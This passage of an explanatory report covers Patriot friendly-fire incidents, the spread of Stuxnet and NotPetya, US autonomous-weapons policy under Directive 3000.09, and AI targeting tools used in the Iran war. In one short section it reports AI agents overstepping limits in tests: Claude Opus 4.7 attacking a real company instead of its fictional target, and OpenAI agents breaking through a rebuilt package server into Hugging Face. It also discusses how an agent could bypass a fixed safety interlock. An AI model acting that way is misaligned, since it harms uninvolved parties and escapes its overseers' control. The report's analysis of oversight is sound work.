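In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which suggests they were weighing its reliability.

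The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 44% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The figure is based on 516 trials, about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who kept a first answer that was already right.

The low error rate is encouraging, but good judgement was much easier in the experiment than at a Patriot control station. Cadets gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, while a Patriot crew saw the machine's classification first. In the easier rounds, the picture also contained everything the cadets needed to check the advice. Nobody's life depended on the answer, and the cadets had not spent months watching the system get things right. The public sample also dated from 2022, three years before the cadets took part, so the cadets' greater familiarity with AI may explain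 some of the difference.

### What a minute is enough for

A Patriot crew with 60 seconds to decide has ample time to read a number on a screen but may not have time to consult headquarters. Suppose the crew needs 15 seconds to notice a track and check for an IFF reply, 20 seconds to pass its position through a neighbouring battery, 30 seconds for headquarters to compare it with known flights, and 15 seconds to hear back. The total is 80 seconds. If a data link had already put headquarters' air picture on the crew's screen, the same check might take 20 seconds. In the Tornado case, more information would probably have helped more than faster operators.

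Waiting would also have helped the Tornado, but a Patriot crew facing a real missile could die while it waited. ARI proposes a minimum delay to protect human review of AI recommendations. That makes sense for a strike on a fixed target such as a building, but it could stop a missile defence from firing in time.

Unstopped missiles are a real danger. In February 1991, a software fault prevented a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from engaging a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

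A rough calculation shows how strong the case for firing can be. Suppose an unstopped missile would kill 28 people, a mistaken launch would kill two, and interceptors never miss. If *p* is the probability that the symbol represents a real missile, firing saves lives on average when

**28 × p > 2 × (1 − p)**

This is true whenever *p* is above about 7%. With nine real missiles and 20 false tracks, *p* is 31%, so a crew that could not check a track would do better to fire. With 200 false tracks, *p* falls to about 4%, and the crew would do better to hold fire. Most missiles kill fewer than 28 people, which raises the threshold, while a chemical warhead could lower it. The right policy depends heavily on the rate of false alarms, but the Army had not told all its crews that false tracks were a known problem.

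Hawley accepts a high level of automation for attacks in which dozens of missiles arrive together, because operators who insist on approving each launch may be overwhelmed. He objects to using automatic mode without regard to the surroundings. In Iraq, missiles were rare and friendly aircraft flew constantly, so firing automatically could be wrong on a quiet night even if it would be right in a mass attack.

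After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought that ballistic missiles often flew too fast for crews to get permission in time, so the order effectively disabled the Patriots. This was dangerous because a missile could have got through, but Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction might have done.

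### What changed afterwards

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, sharing information better between air-defence systems, and repairing IFF. In Britain, the senior RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

The US Army added oversight of decisions to fire. It also put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews how to question a classification. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still not much longer and that soldiers changed jobs before becoming proficient. When tests of new Patriot software did not follow the script, crews still made the same kinds of mistake.

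IFF has also remained a problem. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that no one had thoroughly fixed it, since it was already known to perform poorly in exercises. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and a second missile narrowly missed another. The ship's captain, not an automated system, decided to fire. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know that the ship's IFF was failing. Navy investigators found related software faults on other ships.

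Pilots can also shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake. In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported that another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026. The crews of all four aircraft survived.

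## Stuxnet and NotPetya, military software that spread beyond its targets

Stuxnet and NotPetya were programs that copied themselves from computer to computer, and neither was AI. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, was built to sabotage an Iranian nuclear plant. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. NotPetya destroyed data around the world in June 2017, and the American and British governments blame the Russian military. Both programs spread far beyond their targets, to tens of thousands of other computers. They are the best-documented cases of offensive state software leaving its intended environment.

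A self-copying weapon needs one limit on which computers it reaches and another on which of those it damages. Stuxnet's limit on spread failed, but its limit on damage largely held. NotPetya had no comparable limit on damage.

### How Stuxnet reached an isolated plant

The plant at Natanz enriches uranium in thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors spin about a thousand times a second and break easily. Small industrial computers called *controllers* run the motors and valves. Engineers program the controllers from ordinary Windows computers, which they usually keep off the internet.

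The *Stuxnet Dossier* (February 2011), by the security company Symantec, suggests that the attackers first infected the computer of a contractor or an insider, and that a memory stick then carried the program to plant computers isolated from the network. Symantec labelled this scenario speculation. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, was more confident that the attackers used contractors, who had permission to connect their computers to the plant's most critical systems but protected those computers less well than the plant protected its own.

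Symantec's evidence about the outbreak's origin is stronger. Each copy of Stuxnet carried a record of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten at five organisations, all of which had a presence in Iran.

The air gap did make the attack harder. Stuxnet's makers could not see inside the plant or expect to send the program instructions once it was there, so they had to decide in advance what it would do and build in everything it needed for the sabotage.

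### Why the limit on spread failed

*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the earliest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through infected project files for the controllers' engineering software. Versions from 2009 onwards also copied themselves across local networks and onto memory sticks. Langner suspects that the attackers had by then lost direct access to the people who could carry the program in.

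The later versions still had some restrictions. They did not try random internet addresses, as many such programs do, and a copy on a memory stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. But the limit on each stick did not cap the total number of infections, because an outbreak dies out only if each infected computer infects fewer than one other on average. If every infected computer passed the program to one stick, and every stick infected three more computers, a single infection would become more than 88,000 after ten rounds.

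By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet in more than 155 countries. About 60% were in Iran, which leaves some 40,000 elsewhere. The true total was probably higher, because Symantec could count only computers that contacted the attackers' servers.

Langner argues that contractors who worked at Natanz carried Stuxnet to their other clients, and that remote connections between companies took it abroad. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller, because infected controllers held only the sabotage code, without the part that spreads.

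It is less clear whether the attackers minded. Symantec described the wider infections as unintentional "collateral damage", but thought the attackers might have considered them necessary. Langner points out that Stuxnet sent its makers the addresses of infected computers, and concludes that they expected and accepted its spread. This feature is good evidence that they foresaw some spread, but not that they foresaw 100,000 infections.

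### Why the limit on effect largely held

On nearly all of those computers, Stuxnet sabotaged nothing. Its 2009 version altered only a particular model of controller, and only if it was connected to at least 33 motor drives from either of two manufacturers, one in Finland and one in Tehran. Stuxnet then monitored the drives for about 13 days and interfered only if they had been running in the expected range of speeds. A cement works with the same brand of controller would almost certainly not have met these conditions. There is no publicly documented case of Stuxnet wrecking equipment at another plant, although the owners of infected computers still had to find and remove it.

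Stuxnet's tests worked like an interlock, but they are weak evidence that the attackers cared about bystanders. The attackers had another reason to spare the wrong factories, since breaking machinery there would have exposed the operation. And a lawful plant running the same equipment in the same way would have passed the tests and been attacked.

Even the damage at Natanz is uncertain. Langner notes that nobody outside the plant knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the centrifuge problems reported in 2009 could have had other causes. He thinks the attackers wanted to wear out the centrifuges gradually, because sudden mass destruction would have revealed the sabotage.

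The earlier version of Stuxnet was designed to hide the attack from the operators who might have stopped it. It took over the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure, recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them to the control room while the real pressure rose. Operators who see normal readings have no reason to intervene, so the attack could have gone undetected indefinitely. The protection system failed as an interlock because it was software that an attacker could rewrite.

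The attackers could not reliably stop Stuxnet either. It contained a routine for removing itself from Windows computers, but Langner found nothing that could disable the code already on infected controllers. In August 2010, Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked the servers the attackers used to monitor and update the program. This protected Iran from new instructions but also left the attackers unable to change what Stuxnet did.

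### NotPetya

The British government judged that the Russian military was responsible for NotPetya, DW reported, and the United States issued a similar statement the same day. In October 2020, a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over attacks that included NotPetya. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) states that the charges are accusations and that the officers are presumed innocent.

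The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), gives the fullest official account of NotPetya. The attackers tampered with updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies used to send tax information to the Ukrainian government. For just over three hours on 27 June 2017, computers that checked for updates received NotPetya instead. It spread to other computers on the same network using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows, then encrypted their files. The attackers demanded a $300 ransom but could not restore the files, so victims without usable backups lost their data permanently.

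The attackers had information that could have helped them limit the damage. According to the indictment, an earlier false update had collected the official registration numbers of organisations that used M.E.Doc, so the attackers could tell whose computers they had reached. But the indictment describes no check on whether a computer belonged to a Ukrainian organisation before NotPetya encrypted it, and describes NotPetya as designed to spread into connected networks belonging to other victims.

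Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported the security firm ESET's estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. So the attack hit its main target, but it also reached at least 64 countries. One was Russia, where the victims included the country's largest oil producer.

NotPetya left defenders little time to respond. It entered the American drug company Merck through a server in the company's Ukrainian office. About 10,000 machines were infected within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). More than 40,000 were eventually infected. Even a security team that noticed the attack, decided what to do and disconnected the whole company within five minutes would have lost about half of those machines. Only barriers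 already in place between parts of the network could have saved most of them.

### The harm to health care

At 7:23 that morning, NotPetya infected its first computer at Heritage Valley Health System in Pennsylvania, about two hours after the false updates began in Ukraine. Heritage Valley ran two hospitals, 60 doctors' offices and 18 other sites. Staff lost access to patients' histories and laboratory results, and had to repeat tests before operations. The systems for cardiology, radiology, nuclear medicine and surgery were unavailable for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month. The response and recovery cost more than $2 million.

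Heritage Valley's own investigation found that NotPetya had arrived over a private network link with Nuance, a software supplier, according to the lawsuit described in Fierce Healthcare's *Judge throws out Heritage Valley Health System's lawsuit against Nuance*. The HIPAA Journal reported that the attack encrypted 14,800 of Nuance's servers, and that Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw more than three months earlier. Patching Heritage Valley's computers might not have been enough to protect them, because the indictment attributes the spread inside the hospitals to stolen passwords.

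A second hospital, Princeton Community Hospital in West Virginia, made a similar complaint. It alleged that Nuance had set up a "continuously open tunnel" into the hospital's network, and that the attack cost the hospital about $6.8 million after insurance. In *Princeton Community Hospital Association, Inc. v. Nuance Communications, Inc.* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

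Heritage Valley lost its own case against Nuance and later settled a federal investigation into its preparations. Bloomberg Tax's *Health System to Pay $950,000 to Resolve HHS Privacy Violations* (2024) reported that investigators had found failures in its risk analysis, emergency planning and control of access to patient data. Better planning might have shortened the week without clinical systems, though it could not have stopped a Russian attack.

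At Merck, the attack temporarily stopped production. Merck's *Form 10-K* (2018), its annual report to investors, states that the stoppage, along with higher demand than expected, contributed to a shortfall of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The company borrowed doses from the US government's stockpile of children's vaccines, which shows the value of a reserve that does not depend on the manufacturer's computers.

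Merck reported about $260 million in lost sales and $285 million in expenses for 2017, and expected to lose another $200 million in sales in 2018. It later told insurers in a dispute that its losses totaled more than $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. The insurers argued that their policies excluded warlike acts, but a New Jersey court ruled that the exclusion did not apply.

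Worldwide losses from NotPetya are harder to establish. FedEx spent about $400 million, and the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million. The White House estimated the total at billions of dollars, and the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* gave an alleged total of $10 billion.

The New Jersey court noted that there was no evidence of injury or death from NotPetya. This is only mildly reassuring, because the case concerned damage to a drug company's property, not effects on patients, and a delayed operation can harm someone without anyone tracing the harm to a computer attack.

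### What still crosses an air gap

Both programs travelled along routes that people had kept open for ordinary reasons.

| Route | Where it mattered | Why people needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' computers and memory sticks | Natanz (probable) | Engineers had to program and maintain the controllers |
| Software updates | Companies operating in Ukraine | They needed current software to file their taxes |
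| A permanent link to a supplier | Heritage Valley | The hospitals exchanged data with the supplier |
| A network shared between countries | Merck | Offices and factories used the same systems |

Only Natanz is evidence about air gaps, since NotPetya's victims were on connected networks. But isolated sites also need software updates, which someone has to bring in, and a malicious update from a trusted supplier could cross on a memory stick as easily as a legitimate one.

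An air gap would probably have stopped NotPetya, which spread over live connections within minutes. Air gaps are much weaker against an attacker who has years to study a site's contractors. Langner regards the emphasis on air gaps after Stuxnet as a sign that people had misunderstood the attack, but that criticism is too strong as a general rule. A hospital cannot isolate everything, but it can separate its treatment machines from its office computers and open a supplier's connection only when the supplier needs it.

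### If the software could adapt

Stuxnet used fixed checks to identify its target, so Symantec could read the code and work out which plants were at risk. An AI agent that chose its own methods might have to judge whether it had found the right plant, and nobody could verify that judgement in advance by reading a list of conditions. Agents have already made such mistakes in tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company instead of its fictional target.

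An agent that adapts could also overcome protection that defenders now get by accident. Langner notes that Iran later arranged its centrifuges differently, which would have made Stuxnet's first method of attack useless. An agent might notice the change and try something else. Repairs would also be less dependable, as OpenAI learned when agents got through its rebuilt package server.

An adaptive attack would not necessarily be faster. Once online, OpenAI's agents took about three days to break into Hugging Face, whereas NotPetya infected 10,000 machines at Merck in 90 seconds. The most capable models also run on data-centre hardware, so an agent using one would normally need a connection that defenders could cut. An agent working behind an air gap would need a model small enough to run on the computers there.

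The evidence about agents comes from laboratory tests, and how they would behave in a military operation is conjecture. One possible safeguard is a small fixed program, separate from the agent, that releases the destructive code only when the equipment matches a list, as Stuxnet did. This would work only if the agent had no other way to do damage. An agent that could write its own code and controlled a plant's engineering computers could bypass the program.

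## US Directive 3000.09 and limits on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's main policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It sets out what the designers, testers and commanders of these weapons must do. It does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a successor to Stuxnet. The directive's limits contain a weapon only if engineers build them into the design and officers respect them.

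### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. It defined an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the directive's purpose was to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or things that commanders did not mean to attack, such as the two aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003.

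The current public version of the directive is the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, mainly to include ethical principles, a flow chart for officials and a new working group. Experts told Breaking Defense that these additions clarified the approval process without adding major new restrictions.

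Directive 3000.09's central requirement is that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by deciding where, when and against what to send the weapon, and leave the rest to software. The vague wording lets the same rule cover missile defences that must act within seconds and strikes that planners prepare for days, but it also makes violations hard to prove.

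The glossary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an archive copy of the directive, defines a *semi-autonomous* weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class, such as every tank of one model, does not count as a selection. A missile programmed to find and destroy any tank of that model is therefore autonomous.

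### Testing and senior review

The directive requires testing in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers also have to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Most autonomous weapons then need approval from senior officials at two points, and sometimes again later:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check the design. It must allow for human judgment, keep to limits of time and area, and take account of risks to anything that is not a target. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review.
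2. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman check the test results, the training and the final legal review. They also confirm that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.
3. If the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures later change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them, the weapon goes through both reviews again.

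The requirement for a new review is much like the rule that a medical AI approved for adults needs new approval for children. The review requirement is harder to apply to a system that engineers retrain every few weeks, because each update might be too small to require a new review even if 20 updates together produced a very different weapon.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks by missiles, aircraft or other equipment. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense because such defences have existed for decades, have little time to act, and are still subject to the testing rules. However, it means that senior review does not cover a type of weapon known to have killed friendly aircrew.

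The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens or whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular system.

### A loitering munition with three limits

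A *loitering munition* is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a commander sends one to destroy enemy air-defence radars mounted on trucks. For 40 minutes, it may attack any vehicle in a 5 km by 5 km area that its software classifies as this type of radar. Because the commander has chosen a class of target rather than particular vehicles, the munition is an autonomous weapon and needs senior review.

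| Limit | What it prevents | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Area of 25 square kilometres | An attack on a friendly radar ten kilometres away | Jamming or false satellite signals, which leave the munition wrong about its position |
| Window of 40 minutes | An attack hours later, when the commander's information is out of date | Civilians who arrive within the 40 minutes |
| One type of radar | An attack on a bus or an ambulance | A decoy, or a civilian truck that looks similar to the software |

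Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. This works well when jamming only blocks the satellite signal. Suppose a munition is one kilometre inside the boundary of its permitted area, and without the signal the error in its estimated position grows by 100 metres a minute. After ten minutes the error reaches one kilometre and the munition could be outside the area, so it ends the engagement.

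A convincing false signal is more dangerous because it does not trigger the rule. If an opponent shifts the munition's apparent position by ten kilometres, the munition could attack the friendly radar while its calculated position is in the middle of the permitted square. A second method of navigation, such as comparing the ground below with a stored map, would help because the false signal does not affect it.

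The time limit lowers the chance of meeting civilians without removing it. Suppose groups of civilians enter the area at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one group arrives during the window is

**1 − e^(−window in minutes / 120)**

This is about 8% for ten minutes, 28% for 40 minutes and 95% for six hours. But a shorter window gives the munition less time to find a radar that its crew keeps hidden.

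If a bus full of civilians is parked beside a real radar, the munition can destroy both without breaking any of its three limits. Preventing this requires a sensor that can recognise the bus or an operator who is watching. If the dive takes 20 seconds and the munition can turn away until three seconds before impact, the operator has 17 seconds to stop the attack. An operator who takes four seconds to notice the bus and six to decide can stop it with five seconds to spare, allowing two seconds for the command to arrive. If the same operator is watching ten munitions and takes ten seconds to notice the bus, the command arrives after 18 seconds, which is one second too late.

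A decoy may only waste the munition, but an opponent could place one next to a clinic. Checking with the operator helps little if the operator sees only the image that fooled the software. The directive lists decoys, jamming and false signals among the causes of failure, so testers should include them, though they can't test against decoys that an opponent invents later.

Ending an engagement also requires a safe state, and a munition in flight cannot simply switch off. It might return to its launch point or crash in a place planners have chosen because nobody lives there. A munition that ends an engagement because it is lost may be unable to find either place.

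### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

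Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a shift in priority from careful governance to fast adoption. That is fair as a summary of its overall aim, but the memorandum does not direct the Pentagon to drop the human-judgment requirement or the senior review. It also requires AI systems to be *controllable*, meaning that people can monitor a system and correct its behavior. A loitering munition that has lost its radio link would have difficulty meeting that standard, so a strict reading of the memorandum could lead to tighter rules.

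The deadline was 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a revised directive by early December. It could have issued one without announcing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may remain secret even if the directive is published.

One difficulty is deciding what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them, amid disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" meant. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further and proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system. This would matter if a program chose the munition's area and target class and the commander merely accepted its choices, because the munition would then be staying within limits that software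 had set.

In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December on the next steps for establishing it.

### Proposals in Congress

The Pentagon can change its own directives, but it needs Congress to change a law. In June 2026, House and Senate committees put provisions on autonomous weapons into their drafts of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) compares the two drafts.

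The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would write the existing review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Under it, weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

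The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. But it supports autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Its most useful idea may be a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With such a record, the Patriot crews in Kuwait in 2003 could have learned about the false missile tracks that a battery in Jordan had already seen. The requirement to record targeting data would also help, since investigators of the F/A-18 shootdown had to work with conflicting accounts.

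The draft depends heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against adaptive opponents. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave too few people to run the realistic tests the draft would legally require.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on 5 June, the same day Trump signed his memorandum. The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let it decide the details. The Senate committee finished its draft five days later. Liang described the Senate provisions' path through Congress as uncertain. Neither committee's text can bind the Pentagon unless both chambers pass a common version that becomes law.

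### The GAO review of Pentagon AI projects

In October 2026, Congress received some evidence on how closely the Pentagon follows its own policies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. Directive 3000.09 requires AI weapons to be consistent with this programme.

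GAO surveyed ten parts of the military about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, and some were at an early stage. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gave the main answers:

- Most officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the programme's six guiding principles.
- Six of the ten had identified risks in using their projects in operations.
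- Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use.

It is not necessarily a bad sign that six had identified risks, because a team that looks for risks should find some. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring plan before an autonomous weapon enters service. However, the survey does not show that these three projects were weapons or were close to entering service.

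Ten projects are also a small part of the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post summarising the review, notes that GAO did not consider its survey representative. The survey can show that gaps exist, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

GAO's findings about the offices in charge do not depend on the sample. The Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, which Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. According to Bot Mutiny, the council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the military told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during that time. Air Force officials also complained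 that they could not see enough of how suppliers' models worked, which makes it harder to test the models or explain their failures.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's duties and how often it meets, and that it deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. GAO told NPR that the Pentagon had made neither change by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the report came out. GAO also found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacant posts while it reorganised the office, which is a stronger reason to doubt that it will fix the shortage.

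### The Red Cross proposal and the UN talks

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban those that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and would allow others within limits.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | No general ban on any class of target, including people | Only objects that are military by nature |
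| Time and area | Whatever is consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions | Limits that allow human judgment and control over a specific attack |
| Civilians nearby | Designers must account for risks to non-targets | Use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects |
| Human control | Operators need clear ways to activate and deactivate functions | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation |
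| Legal force | Pentagon policy, which the deputy secretary can partly waive | A binding treaty |

Neither text sets a maximum number of minutes or square kilometres, so they are closer on time and area than they first appear. They differ more on civilians. An enemy radar is military by nature, so the loitering munition could attack it under either set of rules. But a place that civilians enter every two hours would probably fail the Red Cross test from the start, and the commander would have to use another weapon. The same munition might be acceptable over open sea or an empty desert.

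Many governments support international rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks. The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where governments decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Those governments asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement for a conference in November 2026, without settling whether it would be binding. A new protocol takes effect six months after 20 countries accept it, so these negotiations could not produce a binding rule before mid-2027.

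### Whether limits handicap the side that keeps them

The White House memorandum asserts that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. If that is true, a country that restrains itself could be at a disadvantage. For example, if an army launches ten loitering munitions that need an operator's approval to attack, and jamming cuts the link to eight, only two can strike. An opponent whose munitions need no approval could still use all ten. Hegseth made a broader version of this argument in January 2026, when he said the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

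This is a strong argument against requiring live approval for every attack, especially in a war with heavy jamming. It is weaker against limits that a commander sets before launch, such as an area, a time window and a target class, because these are stored on board and need no radio link. The limits prevent some attacks, but mostly on targets that the commander did not intend to attack.

Removing limits can also weaken an army. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force restricted the Patriots so tightly that Hawley considered them effectively disabled. Commanders may stop using a weapon they can't trust near their own forces, so some of the testing and review that delays a weapon's deployment also makes commanders more willing to use it.

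Supporters of a treaty argue that national policy is not enough because a government can waive or rewrite its own rules, most easily when they get in the way during a war. A treaty would also bind opponents who joined it, which partly answers the complaint that restraint would be one-sided. But some countries might refuse to join, and members might cheat. Cheating could be hard to detect because autonomy is mostly a matter of software. A drone that needs a human pilot during an inspection might not need one after an update.

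A treaty that restricts targets and places would be easier to enforce than one that requires a certain amount of human judgment. Inspectors would struggle to prove that nobody approved a particular strike, but they could often establish what it hit, where it happened and whether civilians were present. Enforcement would be easier still if the treaty also required weapons to keep the kind of targeting records that the Senate committee proposed.

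## Language models on classified military networks

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that choose their own targets, but software can also influence an attack by advising the people who choose targets. During the 2026 war with Iran, US planners reportedly used a targeting system that included Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks. Claude fired no weapons and could affect the war only through what Lampson called the legitimate channel, the output that people are supposed to read.

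### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

A cloud company can run a copy of a developer's model weights in data centres that are approved for secret information and not connected to the internet. In November 2024, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division and the data-analysis company Palantir announced they would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies in this way. Anthropic later made Claude Gov, a version for classified work that refuses fewer requests involving secret material.

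A planner with a security clearance types a question, software adds relevant classified documents, and the model answers on the same network. Answering does not change the model's weights, so a secret in a planner's question does not become part of the model unless someone retrains it on that question.

Isolation keeps the documents away from the developer and from foreign spies. It also makes it much harder for outsiders to send the model malicious instructions, or for an agent to break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did. But people still have to bring in software updates and data, as they did at Natanz, and an insider can misuse the system. Isolation also doesn't limit what planners do with the model's answers, so a wrong answer can still lead to a strike hundreds of miles away.

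### From data to an approved strike

The Pentagon's main AI targeting tool is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a way to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describe how it now works. A hypothetical enemy radar station would pass through these steps:

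1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data.
2. It combines them into one picture of the battlefield, on which the station appears.
3. A planner asks for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations, ranked by importance.
4. Maven identifies the unit best placed to attack and suggests a route and a weapon.
5. Officers review the target, and a commander approves the strike.
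6. After the strike, the system reads the damage reports and produces a new list.

Accounts of Claude's part in this differ. Klare writes that Claude and Maven together can generate and rank target lists. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. According to Albergotti, Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. The difference matters for oversight because an officer can check a summary against the original document, while a ranked list also determines which sites the officer considers.

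Many fixed targets go through a slower process. Albergotti's sources said that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list compiled over decades and subject to review by military lawyers. Reviewers recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images.

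Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets (Defense One, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using AI tools against Iran, and said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name the tools (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). He also said that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days.

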